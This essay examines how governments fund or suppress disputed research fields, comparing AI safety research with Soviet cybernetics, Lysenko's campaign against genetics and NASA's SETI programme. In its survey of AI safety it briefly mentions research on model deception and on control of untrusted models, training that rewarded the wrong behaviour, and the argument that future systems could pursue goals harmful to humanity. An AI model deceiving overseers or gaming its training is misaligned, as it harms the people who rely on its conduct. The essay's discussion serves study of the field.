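# How governments adopt or reject contested AI safety research programmes

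## What governments decide when they fund a disputed field

Governments pay for much of the world's scientific research and must decide which fields to fund. In most fields, such as chemistry or oceanography, specialists agree that the work is worth doing and disagree only about details, so governments just have to decide how much to spend. Occasionally, a ministry or legislature has to act on a field while qualified people still dispute whether it has any merit. The Soviet leadership had to do this with genetics and cybernetics after the Second World War. Britain and the United States have been doing it since 2023 with AI safety research, which means work on making AI systems behave as intended and on measuring and limiting the harm they can do.

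A contested research programme is a line of research whose object, methods or aims qualified people dispute. In his 1973 radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos described a research programme as a hard core of claims that its followers refuse to give up, a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails, and a set of problem-solving techniques. He argued that every programme has unexplained anomalies from the start, as Newton's did with the motion of the moon. So a list of a field's failures is not enough for an official to decide whether to fund it.

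### Object, methods and aims

In a dispute about the object, the two sides disagree about whether the thing under study exists. Phrenologists in the early nineteenth century claimed that the brain consists of separate organs for faculties such as benevolence and combativeness, and that a bump on the skull shows the size of the organ underneath. If there are no such organs, even a careful phrenologist has nothing to measure. In a dispute about methods, both sides accept that the object exists, but one side denies that the field's techniques can reveal much about it. People who accept the object and the methods may still oppose the aims, because they think the knowledge will serve the wrong people or draw attention from something more urgent.

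These three disputes call for different decisions. Evidence can settle whether the thing being studied exists, so a government may reasonably fund a little research to find out. If the doubts are about methods, it can attach conditions to the funding, such as outside review. Experiments can't settle whether the aim is legitimate, which in a democracy is for elected politicians to debate. Opponents have a reason to mix the three, since criticising a programme's methods sounds more neutral than objecting to its purpose.

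Cybernetics, the main historical case, drew all three objections. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed it in 1948 as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the set temperature and switches the heating to reduce the difference. A person reaching for a glass does something similar with eye and arm, and so does a gun tracking an aircraft, a problem Wiener had worked on during the Second World War. He claimed that one mathematics of signals, noise and correction covers all of these. Sceptics doubted that anything so general was a single subject, complained that its enthusiasts argued by analogy, and worried about how states and employers would use it. The Soviet press attacked cybernetics in the early 1950s, but the state had adopted it by the early 1960s.

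### What AI safety research contains, and who disputes it

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) surveys the field. One part is alignment, the attempt to make a system pursue what its developers or users intend, for instance by training a model on people's preferences between its answers. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, because its behaviour may not reveal how it reached an answer or whether it is deceiving anyone. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities test whether a model can, for example, give instructions for synthesising a dangerous compound. Research on oversight addresses the worry that people will be unable to check systems that know more than they do. One proposal is debate, in which a system defends its answer against a second system, often a copy of itself. A person then decides which system won, even though they could not have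 judged the answer on their own. Researchers can test such a method on a task that the model does better than the supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good results from the model, and the expert marks them.

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72 per cent were on interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model as a malicious user would). Deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk and the control of untrusted models together accounted for 28 papers. The count leaves out reports that laboratories and institutes publish outside conferences, so the true share of work on these topics is probably higher.

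The dispute over the field's object of study is mostly about catastrophe. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) described AI safety as a young community facing debate over when, and if, its concerns would materialise. That description is now dated, because researchers can test existing systems for dangerous capabilities. People still disagree about the argument that more capable successors would pursue long-term goals without supervision, and that those goals would tend to conflict with human flourishing because gathering resources helps with almost any goal. Proponents cite cases in which training rewarded the wrong behaviour as early evidence. A critic can accept the evidence about today's models but reject the inference to human extinction.

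*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, with a risk that everyone ends up thinking alike. The paper proposes a code requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can check them. Outsiders, including members of Congress in a 2023 letter, had already questioned the field's quality. Silva and Oduro also object that 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated metrics, while about one per cent study people. How much that matters depends on the claim. Human participants are unnecessary for studying a model's internal computations, but probably necessary for showing that a safeguard protects users.

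*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes two opposed complaints about aims. Researchers in AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, say that talk of distant catastrophe postpones justice for people whom AI harms today. Safety researchers answer that the ethicists' recommendations are hard to put into practice. The first complaint assumes that the two fields compete. In the conference figures, ethics papers grew from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and kept an overall share of 5 to 7 per cent, so safety did not simply crowd them out, although their share did fall at the mainstream technical conferences. These figures don't measure competition for ministers' attention, which may be scarcer than space at conferences.

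Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, including present harms such as bias. They oppose a common narrower usage that reserves the name for catastrophic risks from future systems, because the boundary of a field affects which research gets priority and which experts policymakers consult. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work, likewise found a wide range of risks under the label. Silva and Oduro adopted the narrow definition, because AI developers use it in their own safety policies, and found that only 11 per cent of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups. The two studies counted different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to, and Silva and Oduro concede that their definition accounts for part of the separation they found between safety research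 and work on present harms.

Some research could be labelled either AI safety or AI ethics. Several papers, for example, found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English. The filters are a safety measure, but the researchers published their findings as ethics. A government that invites proposals for "AI safety research" has to decide whether such a study qualifies. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that governments are looking to safety and ethics researchers for guidance while those researchers dispute the labels.

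### Instruments and outcomes

A state has five main instruments for dealing with a field of research.

- Its own institute. The state hires the researchers and sets their questions. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from a Washington think tank, the American one sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.
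- Grants. Researchers propose projects and reviewers choose among them. In a disputed field, the choice of reviewers can come close to deciding the result.
- A directed programme. Officials pick a problem, pay several teams to work on it for a fixed period, and drop the ones that get nowhere.
- A legal ban. It may forbid the work itself, or only forbid spending public money on it, which leaves private funders free.
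- A regulation that requires tests. The state need not pay for any research. Companies have to show that their products passed, so they pay for the research that makes the tests possible.

A government can respond to a disputed field in four ways. It can suppress the field, using state power to stop its research, teaching or publication. It can neglect the field, neither stopping it nor paying for it. It can adopt the field by giving it money, staff or official standing. It can also adopt the field but change its content, keeping the parts it finds useful and dropping or renaming the rest. People who judge success only by funding will count this last outcome as a success, but the field's founders may disagree.

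### Boundary-work

Officials can seldom judge a disputed field themselves, so they rely on someone else's account of what counts as science. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) used the term "boundary-work" for arguing over what counts as science in order to gain or deny authority and money.

His example comes from early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, where George Combe, a leading phrenologist, and the city's anatomists both claimed to speak for science. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments that contradicted Combe's view of the cerebellum, and Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Hamilton asked him to name a single practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on it. Combe answered that the experts had already shown their contempt and could not judge fairly, and he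 told his audiences to go and observe for themselves. The anatomists won, and Combe did not get the university's chair of logic. The Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and Combe could not form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science.

The anatomists who rejected phrenology were right, but they also had posts and reputations to protect, and Gieryn treats those interests as part of the explanation for its exclusion. Boundary-work looks much the same whether the excluded field is worthless or sound, so finding it in a dispute is no evidence for either side. Combe compared himself to Galileo, but anyone whom experts reject can make that comparison. The dispute over whether bias research counts as "safety" is also boundary-work, now that the label attracts funding.

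### The policy window

Expert opinion does not explain when governments fund a disputed field, which can have respectable defenders for years and get nothing, then receive an institute within months. Political scientists often explain this timing with a framework that John Kingdon published in 1984. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis present it in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, problems compete for attention, specialists develop proposals, and political conditions shift, all more or less independently. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, and most windows close unused. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that the proposal usually has to exist beforehand, because attention moves on before anyone can work out options from scratch.

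The British response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, is a recent example. Until then the government had planned to let existing regulators handle AI with a light touch. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that a sense of crisis, and talk of a threat to humanity, changed that approach. In November 2023 Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes a "landmark agreement" on AI safety among the countries present. Britain also launched its institute. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, looked back on the same two years and judged that the political opportunity had been too small for what policy groups tried to achieve. Britain still got an institute, perhaps because a government can found one without passing a law.

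DeLeo and colleagues report complaints that scholars who use the framework share its vocabulary but not its definitions. It is also too easy to claim that a window was open after a measure has passed. A careful user would identify the problem, the proposal and the political motive separately, using records from the time.

### One-party rule and democracy

On 31 July 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko told a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy in Moscow that genetics was false biology and anti-Soviet. He later added that the party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report, according to The Scientist's *Stamping Out Science, 1948*. Within a month the Academy of Sciences issued decrees condemning genetics, and geneticists lost their posts.

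A democracy has more independent funders than the Soviet Union did. Soviet geneticists had no charity or rival ministry to apply to, whereas AI safety research had attracted philanthropic organisations and technology companies before either government founded an institute, so it survived official neglect. Critics in a democracy can also speak without fear of prison, whether they are Silva and Oduro attacking a field that governments support or safety researchers attacking a government that ignores them. Finally, a democratic government needs the legislature's consent to spend, has to publish its bans, and may have to defend them in court, which slows both suppression and adoption.

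The difference between Soviet and Western control of science is one of degree. Lakatos, a severe critic of communist rule, remarked that the Western establishment also claims a right to silence what it regards as pseudoscience. A field that gets nearly all its money from one government department partly shares the Soviet problem, because it has few other funders to turn to, though its researchers can complain in the newspapers and leave for other work.

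### Selection and hindsight

Historians write about cases with striking outcomes, so the cases they record are a biased sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments turned down 100 disputed fields over a century and that five later proved sound. Historians will write books about those five and about perhaps two that were notorious nonsense. A reader of these books will conclude that governments were wrong in five out of seven rejections, when they were wrong in five out of 100. Neglected fields are the most underrepresented, because a field that nobody banned or funded leaves few documents.

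Hindsight also makes these decisions look easier than they were. Genetics now looks like an obvious candidate for support and phrenology like an obvious waste, but neither was so clear to the people who had to decide. Lakatos complained that stories of a crucial experiment killing a theory are invented long after the theory has been abandoned. He also recalled that Walter Kaufmann, a distinguished physicist, refuted Einstein's relativity the year it was published. An official who asked for the best evidence that year would have had decent grounds to refuse a grant. Lakatos's own test, that a good programme predicts surprising new facts, comes too late to help such an official. By his telling, the Newtonians waited 72 years for Halley's comet to return and prove them right. He therefore asked for leniency towards young programmes, which may need decades. That seems fair, but he did not say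 when the leniency should end, and Combe could have asked for the same leniency for phrenology.

Past cases show more reliably how a funding decision was made (who had the money, whom the minister listened to, what the law allowed) than whether a current field deserves support. Even in hindsight, it may never be clear whether AI safety research deserved support. If the disaster its researchers fear does not happen, that alone will not show whether their work prevented it or the danger never existed.

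## How a field becomes politically suspect

Between 1950 and 1954, Soviet newspapers and journals turned cybernetics, a subject few of their readers had heard of, into an official pseudoscience. Historians have found no order from the leadership to do so. Because the attacks were all published with dates, researchers can trace an accusation from one article to the next and see how a field can get a bad reputation without anyone deciding that it should.

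### From a magazine cover to a dictionary entry

In January 1950 the American magazine *Time* put the Harvard Mark III computer on its cover, with a line about whether man could build a superman. The computer was drawn in naval uniform because it was going to the US Navy. In May Boris Agapov, the science editor of the Soviet newspaper *Literaturnaya gazeta*, replied in an article called "Mark III, a Calculator". He mocked the capitalist's dream that obedient robots would replace class-conscious workers and soldiers who might refuse to fight. He also mocked Wiener as an old, fleshy, cigar-smoking unknown, as Peters recounts in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (2012).

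Agapov had almost certainly not read Wiener's book. Alexander Sergeev notes in the online magazine T-invariant that the article never uses the word "cybernetics" and that Agapov admitted he knew "no details" about Wiener. In *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), the historian of science Slava Gerovitch concludes that Agapov got everything from that one issue of *Time*, and possibly most of it from the cover.

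Soviet research libraries took Wiener's *Cybernetics* out of general circulation after the article appeared. Some copies apparently stayed in secret military libraries, and engineers passed a few more among themselves. Everyone else had to rely on the critics' accounts of the book.

The psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky wrote the next two attacks. One appeared in a 1951 volume, *Against the Philosophizing Henchmen of American and English Imperialism*, which also condemned the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Rudolf Carnap for supposedly treating thought as operations with signs. The other, "Cybernetics – the 'Science' of Obscurantists", appeared in 1952 on the last page of *Literaturnaya gazeta*, whose editors included Agapov. Yaroshevsky wrote that American imperialism was staking everything on bombs, plague fleas and the philosophical ignoramuses who had concocted cybernetics. Other periodicals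 then published attacks with titles such as "The Science of Modern Slaveholders".

Some months after Stalin's death, the philosophy journal *Voprosy filosofii* published *Кому служит кибернетика* ("Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", 1953), signed only "Materialist". The next year, the fourth edition of the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience" that aimed to turn workers into extensions of the machine. As Krushanov notes in *К истории кибернетики в СССР* (2021), the entry practically copied its abuse from Lysenko's 1948 speech against genetics. Cautious lecturers and editors would consult a dictionary to learn what was safe to say, long after they might have forgotten a newspaper article, so the entry probably did more lasting harm than its length suggests.

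### A campaign that nobody had to order

The party had issued general instructions. In March 1949 the Politburo, its ruling committee, told the editors of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* to criticise current "bourgeois" trends in science and technology. In May 1952 the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy promised to "criticize and destroy" reactionary philosophies that appeared abroad under fashionable new names. Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, finds that scientists had no general rule for choosing between this demand and a second one, to "overtake and surpass" Western science. Neither instruction named cybernetics. Soviet writers had to attack American ideas but could largely choose which ones.

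Gerovitch describes journalists in 1950 looking desperately for material to fill an anti-American quota. The *Time* cover gave them a robot, the US Navy and a boastful headline. Agapov may simply have needed something to write about, but other writers took his article for a signal from above. Their mistake was reasonable, because ignoring a real signal could get them into serious trouble, while following an imaginary one still got them published.

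Yaroshevsky took much of his argument from Agapov, but its content changed. Wiener had said that the computer would devalue the human brain as the industrial revolution had devalued the human arm. He meant this as a warning and called for a society based on something other than buying and selling. Yaroshevsky turned the remark into a doctrine of "semanticists-cannibals" who had concluded that most of humanity must be exterminated. By 1953 "Materialist" was writing that the imperialists wanted only robots and were content for the rest of mankind to perish.

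In *Russian Scandals* (2001), Gerovitch proposes that Cold War propaganda generated the campaign spontaneously, whereas earlier accounts had treated it as the deliberate work of party and government agencies. This is according to his summary of the article on his web page, *History of cybernetics*. The title is the name of a parlour game in which players whisper a message round a circle and find out at the end how it has changed.

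The comparison with a parlour game doesn't fit every critic equally well. "Materialist" quotes Wiener's book at some length, including his doubt that the social sciences can ever supply reliable information, and so must have had access to a restricted copy or taken the quotations from somebody who did. The article also cites foreign critics. The French physicist Louis de Broglie objected to equating the workings of a computer with thought. André Lentin had written in the French Marxist journal *La Pensée* that cybernetics was a cold war weapon against Ivan Pavlov, the physiologist whose theory of reflexes had official backing in the Soviet Union. A Soviet reader would have seen scientists in two countries reaching the same conclusion, although Lentin, as a Marxist, was hardly independent.

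The critics also included serious scholars such as Yaroshevsky, who taught the history of psychology at Moscow State University. The police had arrested him in 1938 and tortured him into confessing to a plot to blow up a bridge in Leningrad. During a later campaign he moved to Tajikistan because he would not inform on his teacher, and he taught there for 15 years. Sergeev thinks that Yaroshevsky believed what he wrote about cybernetics, and that a psychologist had professional reasons to dislike comparisons between people and machines. If so, the abusive attacks included an honest disagreement about the field's subject matter. In the Soviet press of 1952, critics normally objected by accusing their opponents of serving a foreign power, while scholars elsewhere could argue about whether a brain resembles a computer without such accusations.

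Peters reports no direct evidence that Stalin took part in the campaign against cybernetics, a field Stalin seems to have known little or nothing about. Peters speculates that Stalin probably hated it, as he hated every "imperialist" pseudoscience. The lack of evidence is some reason to think Stalin wasn't involved, even though the regime was secretive, because he left written corrections when he took part in the attack on genetics.

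Historians disagree about how much to blame the Soviet system. Shilov (2014), in *Reefs of Myths*, starts from Soviet ideology's claim to a monopoly on ideas, which repeatedly brought ideologists into conflict with scientists. This is compatible with Gerovitch's account, because the regime could create pressure to denounce something while leaving journalists to choose the target. Peters lists other theories and fields attacked in the period, including relativity, structural linguistics and a theory of chemical bonding. He also cites Ilia Novik, an information theorist who recalled that some critics attacked cybernetics with indifference and even fatigue, as one more "normal pseudo-science".

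Krushanov doubts that philosophers ran a proper campaign. He argues that in 1953 the party's leaders were fighting over the succession and nobody was in a position to order one. In his account, the new chief editor of *Voprosy filosofii* probably wanted to mark his arrival with something striking, and the article had no visible consequences. Krushanov works at the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow and is defending his profession's reputation. His argument also covers only the last two attacks, which came after the libraries had withdrawn Wiener's book. He may well be right about the new editor's motives, and we would expect an ambitious editor to act on his own if nobody was directing the campaign.

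Krushanov also repeats a story that a woman on the team that built the first Soviet computer wrote the dictionary entry. The story comes from another author's anonymous source, so it is weak evidence. There is better evidence that computer builders joined the attacks on cybernetics. The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* describes leading computer scientists who denounced Wiener's cybernetics in print while praising their own research, which used cybernetic ideas. Computing survived because the armed forces needed computers, and its specialists protected it partly by letting cybernetics take the blame, so the people best qualified to defend cybernetics had a reason to attack it.

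### Useless and dangerous at once

"Materialist" called cybernetics a barren flower on the tree of knowledge and claimed that it had thrown science back two hundred years, to the French philosopher La Mettrie's picture of man as a machine, and would die out before imperialism did. Yet the same article warned that cybernetics was devoting its "undeniable practical achievements" in computer design to war. Other critics contradicted themselves too. They called cybernetics idealistic, because Wiener had said that information is neither matter nor energy, and mechanistic, because it reduced thought to signals. According to Gerovitch, they also called it both utopian and dystopian.

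A false theory can do harm, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. "Materialist" mostly distinguished the theory from the machines, which the article praised as useful for designing bridges and tall buildings and for economic calculations. But "Materialist" then credited cybernetics with those same machines when arguing that the field was dangerous.

The charges that cybernetics was useless and that it was dangerous reinforced each other politically. The state loses nothing by excluding a useless field, and it can't ignore a dangerous one. Cybernetics was therefore difficult to defend, because proving that it worked would support the claim that it was a weapon, while playing down its power would support the claim that it was idle talk. The usual defence of a young science, that it needs time and may prove useful, answers only the charge of uselessness.

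Few people lost their jobs in the campaign, because hardly anyone in the Soviet Union worked in cybernetics. But it limited what computer specialists felt able to try. Gerovitch finds that they presented the computer as a giant calculator for mathematical physics and played down its use in biology and economics. The Russian translation of Wiener's book came out ten years after the original. Sergeev agrees that the attacks did not stop work on particular machines, but thinks they slowed serious thinking about what computers might become.

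By 1955 *Voprosy filosofii* was publishing defences of cybernetics. One, by Kolman and translated into Czech as *Co je to kybernetika* (1956), begins with the "Materialist" article it answers. Burda suggests in *How cybernetics ceased to be a pseudoscience* that the campaign against cybernetics was milder than the one against genetics, perhaps because it started so soon before Stalin's death. This is possible but can't be tested, and other differences between the two campaigns seem large enough to account for most of the gap in severity.

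### Genetics in 1948

Lysenko had a rival theory and a large institutional following. He taught that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives, so a breeder could reshape a crop by changing the conditions in which it grew. Geneticists rejected this, and the two sides had been competing for years for control of laboratories and university courses and for the trust of agricultural officials. Lysenko's supporters made unrealistic promises to those officials, and the government had reason to listen because it was short of food.

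Stalin edited the draft of Lysenko's 1948 address, which divided biology into "Soviet" and "bourgeois" kinds. He changed "bourgeois" to "idealistic" or "reactionary", and "Soviet" to "scientific". Gerovitch explains the changes by the needs of Cold War propaganda, for which the older language of class had become obsolete. The changes also turned Lysenko's charge that geneticists were doing the wrong class's science into the stronger charge that they were not doing science. This was boundary-work by a head of government, and no scientific body in the country could overrule it.

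On 26 August 1948 the governing body of the Academy of Sciences removed Leon Orbeli as head of the biology division, dismissed Ivan Schmalhausen as director of an institute of evolutionary biology, and closed Nikolai Dubinin's cytogenetics laboratory. Lysenko's followers took over research posts and teaching. Genetics did not fully recover its official standing until the mid-1960s, after Lysenko lost his protector, Khrushchev.

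Genetics suffered more damage than cybernetics partly because it had more to lose. It had laboratories, courses and students that attackers could destroy or take for themselves. Denouncing genetics in 1948 might win a biologist a rival's chair, a bigger reward than the article a journalist got from denouncing cybernetics. A ministry that dismissed its geneticists also still needed people to teach biology and advise on seed, and Lysenko's followers were trained and offering to do it. Neither Agapov nor Yaroshevsky had an alternative science of control and communication to offer in place of cybernetics.

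The party's approval then made the decision against genetics hard to reverse, because Soviet scientists had to say that the Central Committee had been wrong in order to defend the field. By contrast, they could answer an article in *Literaturnaya gazeta* once the political mood improved, since no one important had signed it.

Opposition from a rival faction was not enough to get a field suppressed. In 1949 physicists at Moscow University attacked relativity and quantum mechanics on ideological grounds, partly as a way of fighting their colleagues at the Academy. The Academy physicists reportedly stopped them by pointing out that the atomic bomb depended on those theories. Gerovitch sets out three historians' explanations for why biology was suppressed and physics was not. Nikolai Krementsov attributes it to the two fields' value in the Cold War, Alexei Kojevnikov to the physicists' skill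 or luck in political games, and Paul Josephson also stresses that Stalin's system was arbitrary. Two fields don't provide enough evidence to really choose between these explanations.

### Ridicule in the United States Senate

In the 1970s NASA began planning a search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which would use radio telescopes to listen for signals that nature is unlikely to produce. The dispute was over whether there was anything to find. Nobody knew, and the only way to make progress on the question was to look. American senators could ridicule astronomers for trying, and they controlled NASA's budget.

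William Proxmire, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, gave a monthly Golden Fleece Award to whatever he considered the most wasteful use of public money. In February 1978 he gave it to NASA for proposing to spend 14 to 15 million dollars over seven years on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The award had no legal force, and NASA kept a small amount of work going. In 1981 Congress passed Proxmire's amendment barring NASA from spending money on the search in the 1982 financial year.

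Carl Sagan, an astronomer whom millions of Americans knew from television, went to see Proxmire. Sagan argued that the chance of finding another civilisation depends on how long civilisations survive once they have the technology to destroy themselves. A detected signal would be evidence that some do survive. Proxmire worried about nuclear war and agreed to stop opposing the programme. Sagan also organised a petition in the journal *Science*, signed by about 70 people, including seven Nobel laureates. NASA got roughly 1.5 million dollars for the search in the 1983 financial year.

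NASA began its full search for extraterrestrial intelligence on 12 October 1992, under the deliberately dull name High Resolution Microwave Survey. It planned to examine roughly a thousand nearby stars and scan the whole sky over about ten years, at a cost of around 100 million dollars. On 22 September 1993 Richard Bryan, a Democratic senator from Nevada, persuaded the Senate to remove the programme's funding for the coming year, about 12 million dollars, which was less than a tenth of one per cent of NASA's budget. Bryan joked that after millions of dollars NASA had yet to bag "a single little green fellow". Congress ended the programme that autumn.

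Congress cut SETI while it was looking for ways to reduce a large deficit. A month later it also cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas on which the government had already spent about two billion dollars, although particle physics was not a target of ridicule. Ridicule probably explains why Congress chose a programme as cheap as SETI, since few voters would have noticed a saving of 12 million dollars on anything else. A senator could also attack SETI without political risk, because it brought little money to any state and had no large contractors to lobby for it.

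The cancellation ended public funding but did not ban the research. The SETI Institute, a non-profit organisation in California, raised several million dollars from technology entrepreneurs, including the founders of Hewlett-Packard, and took over the search of nearby stars using equipment developed for NASA. The renamed search, Project Phoenix, began observing from the Parkes telescope in Australia in February 1995 and had examined about 800 stars by 2004. The survey of the whole sky ended, and NASA stayed away from the subject for years. Private money saved about half of the plan, and only because the search was small enough for a few rich people to pay for it.

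### From criticism to exclusion

Harsh criticism did limited damage until somebody who controlled money, jobs or books acted on it. Proxmire's award embarrassed NASA in 1978, but it took his amendment three years later to stop the spending. Agapov's article would have been one sneer among many if libraries had not then removed the book that could have corrected it. The people who act on criticism need not share the critic's views. A librarian or a grants officer may only want to avoid trouble, so it matters a great deal whether others take the criticism for an official signal. University administrators who have no opinion about AI safety research could take American officials' change of vocabulary on the subject in 2025 as such a signal.

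Finding a defender the decision-maker will listen to seems to matter more for a field than the quality of the criticism. Sagan met Proxmire and found an argument that suited him. By 1993 Proxmire had retired, and nobody managed to do the same with Bryan in time. Soviet geneticists had good arguments but no one left to appeal to, because the country's highest authority had already decided. Computer designers were the obvious defenders of cybernetics, but they had a safer way to protect their own work.

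The most destructive attack came from critics who stood to take over the field. Lysenko's supporters had a reason to keep going after they had won the argument, and they could supply replacements for the people they drove out. Bryan wanted a budget cut and publicity, and once he had both, he had no reason to pursue the astronomers to the SETI Institute. An official assessing an attack on a disputed field might therefore ask who will get the field's posts and money if the attack succeeds. The answer gives some idea of how far the critics will go, though it doesn't show whether their criticism is correct.

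Three cases are too few to establish which of these conditions matters most, and the American one differs from the others in too many ways for a reliable comparison. SETI needed only telescope time, some specialised receivers and a few million dollars a year. Cancellation would do more harm to a field that depends on equipment or data only the state can provide.

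## How defence needs and fear of a rival bring funding

Soviet computer specialists around 1950 could get parts, staff and buildings only from the state. They also had to obey the party's conflicting orders to overtake Western science and to destroy its ideology. In September 1950 Mikhail Lavrent'ev, director of the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow, showed his staff photographs of a new American military computer, told them they were 10 to 15 years behind, and gave them five years to catch up. In December 1952 a leader of the institute's party organisation told staff to weed "idealism" out of mathematics and physics. Idealism was the official name for any philosophy that puts ideas before matter, and Western science was supposedly full of it.

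Gerovitch, who quotes both speeches, writes that as a result, critics could accuse an engineer who borrowed from the Americans of "kowtowing" to the West, and one who ignored the Americans of deliberately slowing Soviet science.

### Keeping the machine and dropping the philosophy

The specialists escaped by what Gerovitch calls de-ideologization. They kept a theory's technical content and denounced its suspect philosophy. The mathematician Aleksandr Aleksandrov explained the method in a popular science magazine in the early 1950s. He condemned two Western schools on the foundations of mathematics as idealist, then urged Soviet mathematicians to keep developing formal logic.

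The suspect part of computing was the comparison between the machine and the human brain, which was central to Wiener's cybernetics. In a secret 1952 report, the computer designer Sergei Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh called such comparisons "totally absurd". They also asked for urgent measures to catch up with the United States, which by their count had 11 large digital computers working and 10 more under construction, while the Soviet Union had three under construction.

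Editors and translators applied the method word by word, writing "storage" for "memory" and "data" for "information". A colleague advised Lebedev to avoid the phrase "logical operations" because logic belonged to the philosophers. The editor of the Russian version of Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding paper of information theory, renamed it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission" and called cyberneticians philosophising ignoramuses in his preface. With precautions like these, most of the Western computing literature that Soviet publishers chose to translate came out in Russian within two years.

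Some engineers may sincerely have found the comparison with the brain silly. If so, they gave up nothing they valued by dropping it. The critics of cybernetics also made the bargain easy, because they objected to computers only when people used them as models of living things or societies.

### The decree of January 1950

The first Soviet digital computers were small projects with little official help. Lebedev built one in Kiev with 12 designers and 15 technicians. The president of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences, a biologist, saw little use for it. Isaak Bruk's laboratory in Moscow built another with nine people, one of whom recalled that they built it "semi-legally".

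Soviet leaders committed large sums to computers once they believed the machines mattered for defence. Lavrent'ev reportedly wrote to Stalin to argue that they did. In January 1950 the government issued a secret decree that started two competing projects for large high-speed computers, one at the Academy's institute and one at a design bureau of the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction. Stalin asked for the decree to name the people responsible. The Academy's institute had employed 60 people when it opened in 1948. By April 1952 Lebedev's laboratory alone had almost 150 staff, and the institute had a new building.

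The nuclear weapons, ballistic missile and missile defence programmes then took nearly all the computing time. The Academy opened a nominally civilian computing centre in 1955, and a commission recommended giving at least 20 per cent of its time to unclassified science. The commission's members, all leading defence researchers, largely ignored their own recommendation. That December, Keldysh complained that 140 hours a month were too few for his division's military calculations. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko, who worked at the centre in the 1950s, remembered that the atomic scientists had the computer by day, the rocket designers had it by night, and astronomers got perhaps five minutes.

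Gerovitch finds that this support meant giving up the prospect of modelling biological and social processes. The first attempts to use computers in economic planning came only in the late 1950s, long after American companies had begun using them to handle business data. In 1954, two engineers in Bruk's laboratory, which had one of the few copies of Wiener's book, objected to the military focus. Mikhail Kartsev said that the wider uses of computers interested him more than the military ones, and Nikolai Matiukhin wanted to use them to plan the socialist economy. By the end of 1957, Kartsev was building a computer for radar and Matiukhin was working on air defence.

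Ideology was only part of the cause. Even a biologist with full official approval would have needed computer time, and the armed forces had nearly all of it. He would also have needed to know what computers could do. In 1949 Fedor Maiorov, who taught computing at a Moscow institute, finished a textbook based entirely on published sources. The censors blocked it, and the ministry eventually said only the military publishing house could print it, as a classified book. Gerovitch suspects that the ministry also used secrecy against its competitor, the Academy. In 1955 an Academy engineer complained that they knew more about foreign research than about the rival project in their own country.

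### Whether the bomb saved physics

The best-known story of defence protecting a Soviet science concerns physics in 1949, the year after Lysenko's victory over the geneticists. In *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, Vizgin (1999) argues that physicists used a "nuclear shield" against ideological attack in the 1940s and 1950s, which saved their field from the fate of biology. As physicists tell it, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the bomb project, warned its political supervisor, Lavrenty Beria, that a planned conference on physics would harm the project. Beria, or perhaps Stalin, then cancelled the conference.

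Physicists at Moscow University resented the Academy's hold on journals and money, and after Lysenko's success they saw a chance to attack. The conference's organising committee met 41 times in three months to rehearse the proceedings, invited about 600 people and drafted a resolution. The conference did not open on 21 March 1949 as planned.

Alexei Kojevnikov examined the committee's records, and in *President of Stalin's Academy* (1996) he gives several reasons to doubt the story about Kurchatov. No document supports it. Nobody could safely argue, even in private political conversation, that correct philosophy might harm correct physics. Kurchatov had not yet tested a bomb, so he was in no position to make demands. The Secretariat of the party's Central Committee made the decision, and there is no evidence that Beria or Stalin took part.

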